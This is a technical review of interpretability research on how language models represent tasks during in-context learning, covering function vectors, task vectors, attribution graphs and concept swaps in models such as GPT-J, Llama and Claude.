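Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a rough test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of many few-shot antonym prompts, then added this average at the last token of zero-shot prompts. When they added it at layer 12 of 28, the model gave correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contains information about the task, but also whatever else the prompts have in common, such as their format. To get a cleaner vector, the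 researchers looked for the attention heads that bring the task information to the last token.

For each task $t$ they collected a set $P_t$ of few-shot prompts that the model answers correctly. They ran the model on all of them and averaged the output of every head $j$ in every layer $\ell$ at the last token:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then made uninformative prompts by pairing each example with a random output, as in "hot → small, big → cold, up →". While the model ran on such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, they replaced the output of one head with that head's average from the intact prompts. The head's causal effect is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

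$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

If the probability of "down" rises from 0.10 to 0.25, for example, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.15. The researchers averaged the effects over all prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the highest averages, which they called $\mathcal{A}$. For GPT-J they kept 10 of its 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

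$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The same heads are used for every task, but their average outputs differ from task to task. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples ("cold", "small"), which makes sense if they collect evidence about the task. To use the vector, researchers add it to the residual stream at the last token of an unrelated prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

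Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. Average accuracy on these six was:

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
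| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Adding the plain average of the residual stream instead raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy to only 9.5%, so selecting heads made a large difference. These figures include only questions the model answers correctly after ten examples. They therefore measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x in 68% of cases, compared with 0.3% without it. The "English to French" vector, which came from prompts that translate single words, sometimes had a wider effect. In one example, the model gave the French word for "link" and then continued the whole sentence in French, so the feature may be closer to "write in French" than to "translate this word into French".

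A function vector cannot contain the answer, because it is the same for every input. If someone added it just before the final scoring step, it would raise the scores of the same words after "up" as after "hot". Later layers have to combine it with the input word, so it should work only if enough layers remain after it is added. Todd and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. The effect dropped sharply when they added the vector in late layers.

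A task's vector might work mainly by favouring a type of answer. The logit lens gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" for the capital-cities vector, and plural nouns for the plurals vector. To test whether these words account for the effect, the researchers built new vectors whose logit-lens readout matched the original on its top 100 words. For capital cities, the new vector reached 58% accuracy, compared with 83% for the original. Much of that vector's effect may therefore come from promoting city names. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48% to 5%. The antonym vector's top words, such as "lesser" and "negate", suggest reversal but would rarely be correct answers.

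In newer models, too, the logit lens is a poor guide to which tasks a vector can trigger. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares logit lens scores with the success rates of function vectors in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. Function vectors for naming a word's first letter and an object's colour had success rates of 100% and 90%, while the logit lens scored 8% and 6%. For reversing sentiment, the logit lens scored 100% and the function vector only 36%.

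Todd and colleagues also tried adding and subtracting function vectors. For a list of countries, they added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "name the capital of the first", then subtracted the vector for "copy the first item", which should give "name the capital of the last". In GPT-J, the resulting vector was 60% accurate, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32% for ordinary prompting with ten examples. The same arithmetic for translating the last word into French reached only 6%, compared with 16% for the extracted vector. So these vectors partly separate selecting an item from transforming it, but not reliably enough to assume that they can be combined this way for other tasks.

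### Task vectors from the residual stream

The other 2023 study took the entire state at one position instead of selecting heads. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model's answer to a query $x$ after a set of examples $S$ comes from two stages:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here $T$ is the full model. In the early layers, a process $\mathcal{A}$ (unrelated to the set of heads above) condenses the examples into a vector $\theta$. The remaining layers, $f$, apply $\theta$ to the query without using the examples again.

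In one experiment, researchers used the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which calls for "Yellow". To separate inferring the task from applying it, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", and recorded the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. This recording, the task vector $\theta$, could contain no information about corn. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the residual stream at the arrow with $\theta$ at the same layer. The examples were no longer in the prompt, so an answer of "Yellow" had to come from the vector, the word "Corn" and the model's weights.

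The experiments covered 18 tasks and seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the best choice of $L$, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of normal few-shot prompting, while zero-shot prompts without the vector reached only 10–20%. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in the different LLaMA models. In LLaMA 7B, vectors for the same task clustered together even when they were made from different examples and dummy queries, as expected if they mainly represent the task.

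These runs show that the vector can replace the examples. To test whether a model given both relies on the vector, Hendel and colleagues kept the examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into past tense but the vector came from a task that added "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples gave the last item of a list but the vector came from a task that gave the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. The later layers mostly used the vector, even though they still had access to the examples. However, all 18 tasks were simple and had single-token answers, and the researchers do not claim that longer reasoning works this way.

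*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector has formed when its accuracy is close to few-shot accuracy and higher than zero-shot accuracy. The function vectors of Todd and colleagues easily exceed zero-shot accuracy, but coming close to few-shot accuracy is harder, because it is 100% on the questions they counted. GPT-J reached 57.5% on these with a function vector, so the vector lacks something that is present in the few-shot run.

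### When the task state forms

Both 2023 studies extracted their vectors at the last token before the answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that the task state does not build up steadily over the examples to a peak at that token in Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

The researchers' prompts alternated between "Q:" with an input and "A:" with the answer. At each recurring format token (the letters, the colons and the line break), they tested whether a linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. Separately, they copied the residual stream at that token to the matching token of a zero-shot prompt and tested whether the model then performed the task.

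The probes identified the task almost perfectly at all of these tokens once the prompt contained a full example. Accuracy remained high when the researchers restricted the test to tasks that share vocabulary, so the probes were not simply detecting which words each task uses. However, copying activations worked well only from the colon directly before the answer, and copying them from the other tokens restored almost no accuracy on most tasks. A probe can therefore detect a task at positions where the activation is not enough to make the model perform it, so decoding a property does not show that the model uses it.

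However, the colon after "Q" also carries some usable information about the task, even though it has little effect there. When Li and colleagues copied its activation to the colon before the answer, this partly restored the task. They call the transferable representation "just-in-time" because it seems to form just before the model answers and fade afterwards.

On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from that colon did improve with more examples, in step with the model's few-shot accuracy. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. Even after 32 examples, vectors for these two tasks recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy, although the model kept improving at counting. Counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which may involve several positions or layers. Models from another family, Qwen3, had trouble with the same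 two tasks.

A single vector also has limits when the answer is several words long. For some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a list, one vector inserted at the colon was enough for the model to produce several output words. When each word required a different operation, the vector generally triggered only the first. The states for the later operations formed at the commas before their answers, but inserting vectors at the commas alone did not fully restore those operations either. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that the model spreads the full task over the colon and the commas. A vector from one position probably captures only part of what the model represents about a task with several parts.

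### Recognising the answers and learning the rule

GPT-J can reach 39% accuracy with shuffled examples because, although they contain no rule, they still show what kind of answer to give. A prompt that pairs countries with the wrong capitals still shows that the answer should be a capital, and the model has learned the correct one in training. Earlier work had therefore divided in-context learning into task recognition, which identifies the set of possible answers, and task learning, which learns the mapping from inputs to answers.

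Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads behind the two. They used classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative". The unembedding vectors of the labels span a small subspace of the residual stream, and a head that promotes these labels in any combination must write into it. A head with output $a$ at the last token gets the task-recognition score

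$$\text{TR} = \|\text{Proj}_{\mathbb{Y}}\, a\|$$

where $\text{Proj}_{\mathbb{Y}}$ projects onto the subspace for the label set $\mathbb{Y}$. The task-learning score measures how far the head favours the correct label $y^*$ over the others, relative to its total output in that subspace:

$$\text{TL} = \frac{\text{average over } y' \neq y^* \text{ of } a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\|\text{Proj}_{\mathbb{Y}}\, a\|}$$

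Suppose "positive" and "negative" have perpendicular unembedding vectors of length 1, and "positive" is correct. A head that adds 3 times each vector has a TR score of about 4.2 and a TL score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that adds the vector for "positive" and subtracts the one for "negative" has a TR score of only 1.4, but its TL score is also 1.4, the highest possible.

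In Llama 3 8B, the researchers ablated the top 3% of heads by each score and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%, because the model still usually answered with a label but more often chose the wrong one. Recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attended more to the text of the query.

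Recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed. At the last colon of a prompt, an induction head attends to the labels that came after previous colons. It gathers the possible labels without determining which one fits, which would explain why earlier studies found that such heads both help and mislead models.

Yang and colleagues then altered the prompts so that only one of the two processes could work. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, the model had no mapping to learn, and ablating the learning heads made almost no difference. Ablating the recognition heads still greatly reduced performance. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", ablating the recognition heads had little effect. They take these results as evidence that the processes are independent.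 But a model must recognise arbitrary labels too, and if ablating these heads hardly affects that, other heads probably do it. The score therefore seems limited to finding heads that recognise particular families of labels, even though the highest-scoring heads are fairly similar across datasets.

The best heads for building a task vector depend on the task. For classification, adding the summed outputs of recognition heads to zero-shot prompts raised accuracy to the few-shot level, while learning heads had a weaker effect. For writing short positive or negative film reviews, which has no fixed list of answers, learning heads produced better results, as rated by another language model. Much of the success of task vectors on classification may therefore come from indicating which labels are available.

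Task recognition in this sense concerns the set of answers, but a model could also recognise a complete rule that it learned in training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this possibility in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* by training two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, with each sequence generated by one of $K$ Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. To predict well, the network can either identify which of the $K$ tables produced the sequence and recall it, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone.

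With few chains in training, the network learned to identify the chain. Its first layer extracted pairs of neighbouring symbols, and the second combined them into a representation of the whole chain, comparable to a task vector, which changed how later parts of the network responded to the current symbol. With many chains, the network instead learned to use an induction head, which found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaged over the symbols that had followed them. This method also works for chains that were not in its training data, and it needs no representation of the whole chain. For intermediate values of $K$, the network first learned this general method and later switched to identifying memorised chains.

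These networks are tiny, and no language task is as uniform as a Markov chain. But they show that successful in-context learning isn't proof of a task vector, because a model can succeed by going back to the examples. Gibson and colleagues link which of the two methods a network uses to the diversity of its training data. Some tasks, such as giving antonyms, presumably appear very often in a large language model's training data and others never, so the model may well use both methods.

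### Trained vectors and the limits of a single vector

Extracted vectors depend on what the model happens to compute from a set of examples. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, by Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), drops this dependence and finds the vector by training. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only a vector $\theta$, which the researchers add to the residual stream of zero-shot prompts, to minimise

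$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to the query $x$.

On seven datasets, with vectors added at the last token in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy. Of the extracted vectors, function vectors averaged 37.3% and residual-stream task vectors 37.8%. Ordinary prompts with eight examples averaged just under 80%. Trained vectors were still 78% accurate when added at an unusual position, the fourth token of the prompt, where the extracted vectors fell below 3%.

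The trained vector's high accuracy shows what one vector can make the model do. It is weaker evidence about what the model does on its own, since training can find directions that no set of examples would produce. An extracted vector that works moderately well is therefore better evidence of how a model recognises a task than a trained one that works very well.

Trained vectors help researchers study what happens after the task state has formed. Yang and colleagues took a vector trained on one logical inference dataset, with the labels "true" and "false", and applied it to the other six datasets. It reached 46% on another inference dataset with the same labels and at most 1.3% on the rest. Like the recognition heads, these vectors seem closely tied to particular answer words.

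The researchers also report that a vector's influence on the final layer is largely linear, meaning that one matrix can approximate the combined effect of all the layers in between. This seems to conflict with Todd and colleagues' view that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation, but the difference may be due to the task. The linear analysis used film reviews with two labels, and its matrix turns a given vector into the same shift for every review. That shift can make both "positive" and "negative" more likely, while the choice between them depends on what the model has already computed about the review. A single shift could not produce both "down" after "up" and "cold" after "hot", because those answers require different shifts.

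Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, derived a limit on what an extracted vector can express. They conjecture that it behaves like a single example, formed as a weighted mixture of the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer without softmax, they show that such vectors arise naturally. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the example inputs and outputs and $\beta$ contains the weights, a model with only the mixture to go on estimates the rule as

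$$W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^{\top}$$

This matrix has rank one, which means that it sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, $Y\beta$.

Such a rule cannot handle most tasks that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model must switch the case of each letter. It would need $W'x = y$ and $W'y = x$. Since $W'$ only produces multiples of one vector, $x$ and $y$ must both be multiples of it, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the rule twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c = \pm 1$. The only two-way tasks the rule can handle are therefore copying, where $y = x$, and exact negation, where $y = -x$.

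Dong and colleagues tested this on LLaMA 7B with ten examples per prompt. Task vectors were 91% accurate at converting letters to upper case and 99% accurate at converting them to lower case. On the task that mixed both directions, their accuracy fell to 55%, about the level of guessing, while ordinary prompting stayed at 100%. With task vectors, the model could find the right letter but not the right case. Task vectors also failed on mixed tasks with verb forms and translations, but these results are weaker evidence because ordinary prompting also did much worse on several of them (52% for present and past tense). Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, at 98% and 73%.

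The success with antonyms fits the formula if a model represents "happy" as roughly the negative of "sad". That is questionable because opposites have much in common, and the model may instead treat "give the opposite" as one task that applies to any adjective. The case-switching result is stronger evidence for the conjecture. It applies to vectors that the model forms from examples, and a trained vector might avoid the limit because it need not be a mixture of examples. Supplying several vectors helped a little. On two-way tasks with four examples, a larger LLaMA model scored 67% with ordinary prompting, 70% with one task vector at the final arrow, and 73% with a separate vector at every arrow.

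### Instructions and named strategies

People usually state a task instead of demonstrating it. An instruction might produce the same internal state as a set of examples, or it might trigger the task through a different mechanism. Logit-lens readouts from Hendel and colleagues are weak evidence that the internal states produced by instructions and examples overlap. Their prompts for translation from French contained only word pairs, yet the top words for the task vector included "English" and "translate", which are words an instruction would use. The evidence is weak because the logit lens poorly reflects what a task vector does.

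Li and colleagues cite several studies that extracted transferable task representations from sources other than lists of examples, including one by Davidson and colleagues (2025) that used written instructions. But a vector from instructions and a vector from examples can trigger the same task and still point in different directions or depend on different heads. If the model represented the task the same way in both cases, disabling the heads that matter for examples should hurt performance equally when an instruction states the task. The function vector method needs some adaptation to test this, because it finds heads by comparing intact examples with shuffled ones, and an instruction has no equally obvious shuffled version.

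An instruction can name more than one task, and the model must then select the one that applies. Gurnee and colleagues examined this in their 2026 paper on the workspace, using prompts that name two strategies, repeating and switching. The J-lens readout showed mainly the strategy that applied, even though the prompt named both, so it was not merely listing the prompt's words. When the researchers swapped the two representations inside the model, its choice flipped, so the representation of the strategy influenced the answer. The J-lens suits these strategies because a single word can name each, unlike a task such as "change the case of each letter".

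## How task and object are combined into an answer

The model has to combine the task with the object to choose an answer, because the task's function vector is the same for every input and an object like "hot" could just as well lead to "warm" or "dog". To study how the model does this, researchers have used attribution graphs, which map how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the next word. More recently, they have swapped concepts with the J-lens.

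### Building an attribution graph

Because most neurons are polysemantic, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with their cross-layer transcoder, whose features are easier to label. They tested the replacement on text that an 18-layer model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of the cases.

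A separate replacement model for each prompt matches the original more closely. It keeps the attention patterns (how much each position reads from the others) and the factors used to rescale vectors during normalisation fixed at the values recorded when the original model ran on that prompt. At each layer and position, it also adds an "error node", which is the real MLP output minus the transcoder's output. The replacement then reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. It may still compute them by a different mechanism, in which case it would respond differently from the original to a change.

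With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature's influence on another is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well the source's output, after passing through the residual stream and the attention heads, matches the pattern to which the target responds. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges,

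$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

and the target becomes active if this sum exceeds its threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 2. It gets 1.6 from features for Texas, 1.5 from features for naming a capital, and −0.4 from an error node. The total of 2.7 activates it, but neither of the two positive contributions would be enough without the other.

The graph also has nodes for the tokens of the prompt and for the likely next tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph does not show what produces them.

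The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. An algorithm removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes remain, and researchers group those with similar roles by hand. In a graph for an acronym, for example, Ameisen and colleagues merged three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered.

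Grouping features by hand takes an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate cited in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025), which tries to automate the grouping. In the full graph for "The opposite of small is" in Gemma 2 2B, 73% of the prompt's influence on the answer ran through features, and features and tokens accounted for 91% of the input to the nodes. In the automatically grouped version, these figures fell to 62% and 86%. The percentages measure how much of the replacement model each graph covers. Birardi did not intervene on the real model, so they don't show that the real model works the same way.

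For that reason, researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues first choose and label the groups, then suppress or activate one group in the original model and observe the other groups and the output. To suppress a group, they usually set its activity to a negative multiple of its normal value. Their method blocks knock-on effects within the layers where they make the change, so the effects there are guaranteed to match the graph. They give the most weight to changes in the model's answer, which are better evidence. They estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples that follow are successes from a larger number of attempts.

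### When adding scores is enough

In the simplest way of combining two features, each raises the scores of several words, and the right answer is the only word that both raise. Ameisen and colleagues found roughly this pattern when their 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" (65% probability). One path starts at "plays" and "sport" and activates "say a sport" features, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and activates features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features strongly reduced the score of "basketball" but had less effect on the other group of features, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

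Two moderate contributions can add up to make one word much more probable than the others. Suppose the first path adds 3 to the logits of "basketball" and "football", and the second adds 3 to the logits of "basketball" and "Chicago". If all three words start with equal logits, "basketball" ends up about 20 times as probable as either of the others.

Addition alone cannot handle antonyms and synonyms, however. Consider a model that has to choose between "big" and "little", and let $D$ be the logit of "big" minus the logit of "little". If the operation and the word contribute separately, $D = o + w$, where $o$ depends only on whether the prompt asks for an antonym or a synonym, and $w$ only on whether the word is "small" or "large". The right answers require

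$$o_{\text{ant}} + w_{\text{small}} > 0, \qquad o_{\text{syn}} + w_{\text{large}} > 0$$

$$o_{\text{ant}} + w_{\text{large}} < 0, \qquad o_{\text{syn}} + w_{\text{small}} < 0$$

Adding up the first line shows that the sum of the four quantities is positive, but adding up the second shows that it is negative. Both cannot be true, so some part of the model must respond to a particular combination of operation and word.

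Ameisen and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to individual features. A feature's input is a sum, so a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No single step can therefore turn separate features for the two numbers into a feature for "the sum is 5". The model needs an intermediate layer of features that are each active for one combination.

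They found such features when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes features for sums that end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call these "lookup table" features, since the model seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits. A parallel path estimates that the sum is near 92, and the two paths together select 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. The match may be partly luck, because suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2.

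Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature active in text with no visible sum, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The feature therefore seems to represent a combination that many tasks can use, although it is unclear how the model works out that a citation calls for addition.

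### "The opposite of small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, of "petit" in French and of "小" in Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts have a similar structure, which the researchers divide into an operation (antonym), an operand (small) and a language.

The operand features are active in early layers at the token for "small" and seem to capture that the word is about size. The antonym features are active in the middle layers at the last token, just before the model predicts an opposite. Other features detect the language, for instance from an opening quotation mark in French text, and are active in the first few layers at the last token. The operand and antonym features together activate "say large" features that work across languages, and the language features help turn these into "large", "grand" or "大".

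Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs after pruning, so the most influential features varied more between languages than the active features did. The researchers had picked out these groups as multilingual, so neither figure is an estimate of how much the model shares between languages in general.

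The clearest evidence that the three parts are separate comes from swapping one part and leaving the others alone. To change the operation, the researchers suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". In all three languages, the model then gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. The "say large" features weakened, while features earlier in the circuit stayed the same.

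This swap needed unnaturally high activity. The answer changed only when the synonym features reached about four times their level in the English prompt, and the researchers set them to six times. One possible reason is that the features capture only part of how the model represents the operation, and the part they miss still pushes the model towards an antonym. Very strong changes can also push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. But the answer changed at a similar strength in all three languages, which is easier to explain if the same mechanism is at work in each.

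The synonym and antonym features are not opposite directions, even though the two operations require opposite answers. Every synonym feature's input direction has a positive dot product with every antonym feature's, so the two groups respond to partly similar contexts. Even the most opposed pair of output directions has only a slightly negative dot product. This fits the argument about addition, because the words either operation should promote depend on the word it applies to.

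Lindsey and colleagues changed the operand by replacing the size features at "small", "petit" or "小" with temperature features from an English prompt about "hot". The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. Many other features respond to the word "small" itself, but the researchers chose the size features because, according to the graph, they influenced the answer most.

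The last swap replaced the early features that detect the language with those for another language. The model's answer kept its meaning but changed language. So each of the three parts can vary independently of the other two, at least for these prompts.

### The step missing from the graph

The attribution graphs do not explain how the model turns "small" into "large". The antonym features influence the "say large" features mainly by changing where attention heads attend, and the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues mark this link with dotted lines and describe it as a kind of counterexample that exposes a weakness of their method.

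Attention could plausibly perform this step. An attention score multiplies information from the current position by information from an earlier one, so it can be high for one combination of operation and operand and low for another. A sum of separate contributions could not achieve this for all four combinations of antonym, synonym, "small" and "large". With attention, for example, antonym features at the last token could make a head attend to "small" and copy information that later layers convert to "large". The swaps are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because they show only that changing the operation changes the answer.

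### How far the languages share features

To measure sharing more broadly, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. For two versions with active feature sets $A$ and $B$, they computed

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers overlapped more. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, which use different scripts.

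Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as its default output. The shared "say large" features often directly raise the probability of the English words, whereas output in other languages relies more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. English quotation-mark features work mostly by suppressing other features that would have made "large" less likely and its equivalent in another language, such as French, more likely.

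J-lens experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this view. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "小" ("small"). In the middle layers, the readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese". When the researchers swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from "大" ("big") to "长" ("long"), so the English-labelled vectors helped determine the Chinese answer. This does not show that the model composes an English sentence and translates it, since a direction shared by several languages could rank an English word highest because it is closest to the English output.

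Sharing may be weaker in small models. Birardi's automated grouping failed on the French version of the antonym prompt in Gemma 2 2B, but the procedure may have caused the failure, because it tested French features with English prompts and had no list of French function words. The results improved with French test prompts but remained unreliable.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The antonym prompt contains both the operation and the operand, but sometimes the model has to work out the operand first. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it could infer that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It could also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

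In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a direct path from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

Experiments that suppressed individual groups of features confirmed the main structure. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features active. When "say a capital" itself was suppressed, the model gave answers that were not capitals. So separate parts of the graph determine what kind of answer to give and which state it concerns.

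The researchers then tested the intermediate step directly. They replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and collected the features for California. In the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would have favoured "Austin". Any such link was too weak to outweigh the California features.

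Features for other places worked too, but those for places that are not US states needed stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit for states. The prompt was explicitly about a state, so the part of the model that looks up capitals may depend on more than a general idea of "place".

### Keeping an intermediate result from becoming the answer

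When a model's features tend to promote particular words, those that compute an intermediate result can also promote it as the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The lookup features for 4 + 5 help it do this, but by default they also raise the score of "9", which would be the right answer to "4 + 5 =".

In the graph for this prompt, the lookup features have two competing effects. They push the output directly towards "9". When features for the type of expression detect that there is still a multiplication to do, the lookup features also feed into a path that uses 9 as an input and leads to 27. The expression-type features thus influence what the model does with the sum but do not compute it.

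Lindsey and colleagues say this graph suggests a general strategy, in which the model uses one set of features for basic calculations and others to decide where the results go. The model would then not have to learn 4 + 5 separately for every kind of expression. This strategy would also explain how the same feature can help compute both a plain sum and the year in a citation. A single graph cannot show how common the strategy is.

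A J-lens experiment shows the order of the steps in a longer calculation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49. All three numbers were missing from the readout in roughly the first third of the network, then began to rise together. They separated from about 71% of the model's depth. First 21 reached the top, then 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching activations at different depths affected the calculation in the same order. The intermediate results are thus near the top of the readout well before the model produces its answer, yet it does not output them.

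### Swapping one concept for another

The Dallas experiment exchanged whole groups of features from a sparse dictionary. The J-lens allows a similar exchange with only one vector per concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens readout in the middle layers contained "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

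They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In all three models, swaps with J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than those with logit-lens vectors.

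Swapping the vectors for "spider" and "ant" could change the answer directly, without any step that looks up the number of legs, if the first vector pointed partly towards "8" and the second partly towards "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and varied the layers at which they made each swap. If the concept vectors worked only because they contained part of the answer, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, which supports the view that the model represents the spider first and then computes its number of legs.

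The next experiment tested whether many tasks can use the same vector. For example, the researchers made the same vector swap from France to China in prompts about France's capital, main language and continent. The model responded with China's capital, language and continent. One representation of an object can therefore combine with several operations, and the model does not seem to need a separate representation of France for each task.

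The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four functions for each category. Each category had four items, which makes twelve ordered pairs per function and 192 trials across the sixteen functions. The swap put the right new answer first in 76 trials (40%). At double strength, it succeeded in 101 (53%).

### Why many swaps fail

Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words in none of 48. Swaps between months sometimes succeeded and swaps between animals rarely did, with 34 successes in 96 trials across the two categories.

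Gurnee and colleagues found that a swap's success depended on how strongly the original concept was present in the readout beforehand. They measured this "workspace loading" as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

Part of this relation follows from the method itself. If $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the activation's coordinates along the original vector $v_s$ and the replacement $v_t$, exchanging them changes the activation by

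$$h' - h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

When the original concept is barely present, $c_s$ is close to $c_t$, so the swap changes almost nothing and the model continues as before, whether or not it uses the concept elsewhere in the activation. A swap that fails for this reason is weak evidence against the idea that the model combines separate representations of task and object.

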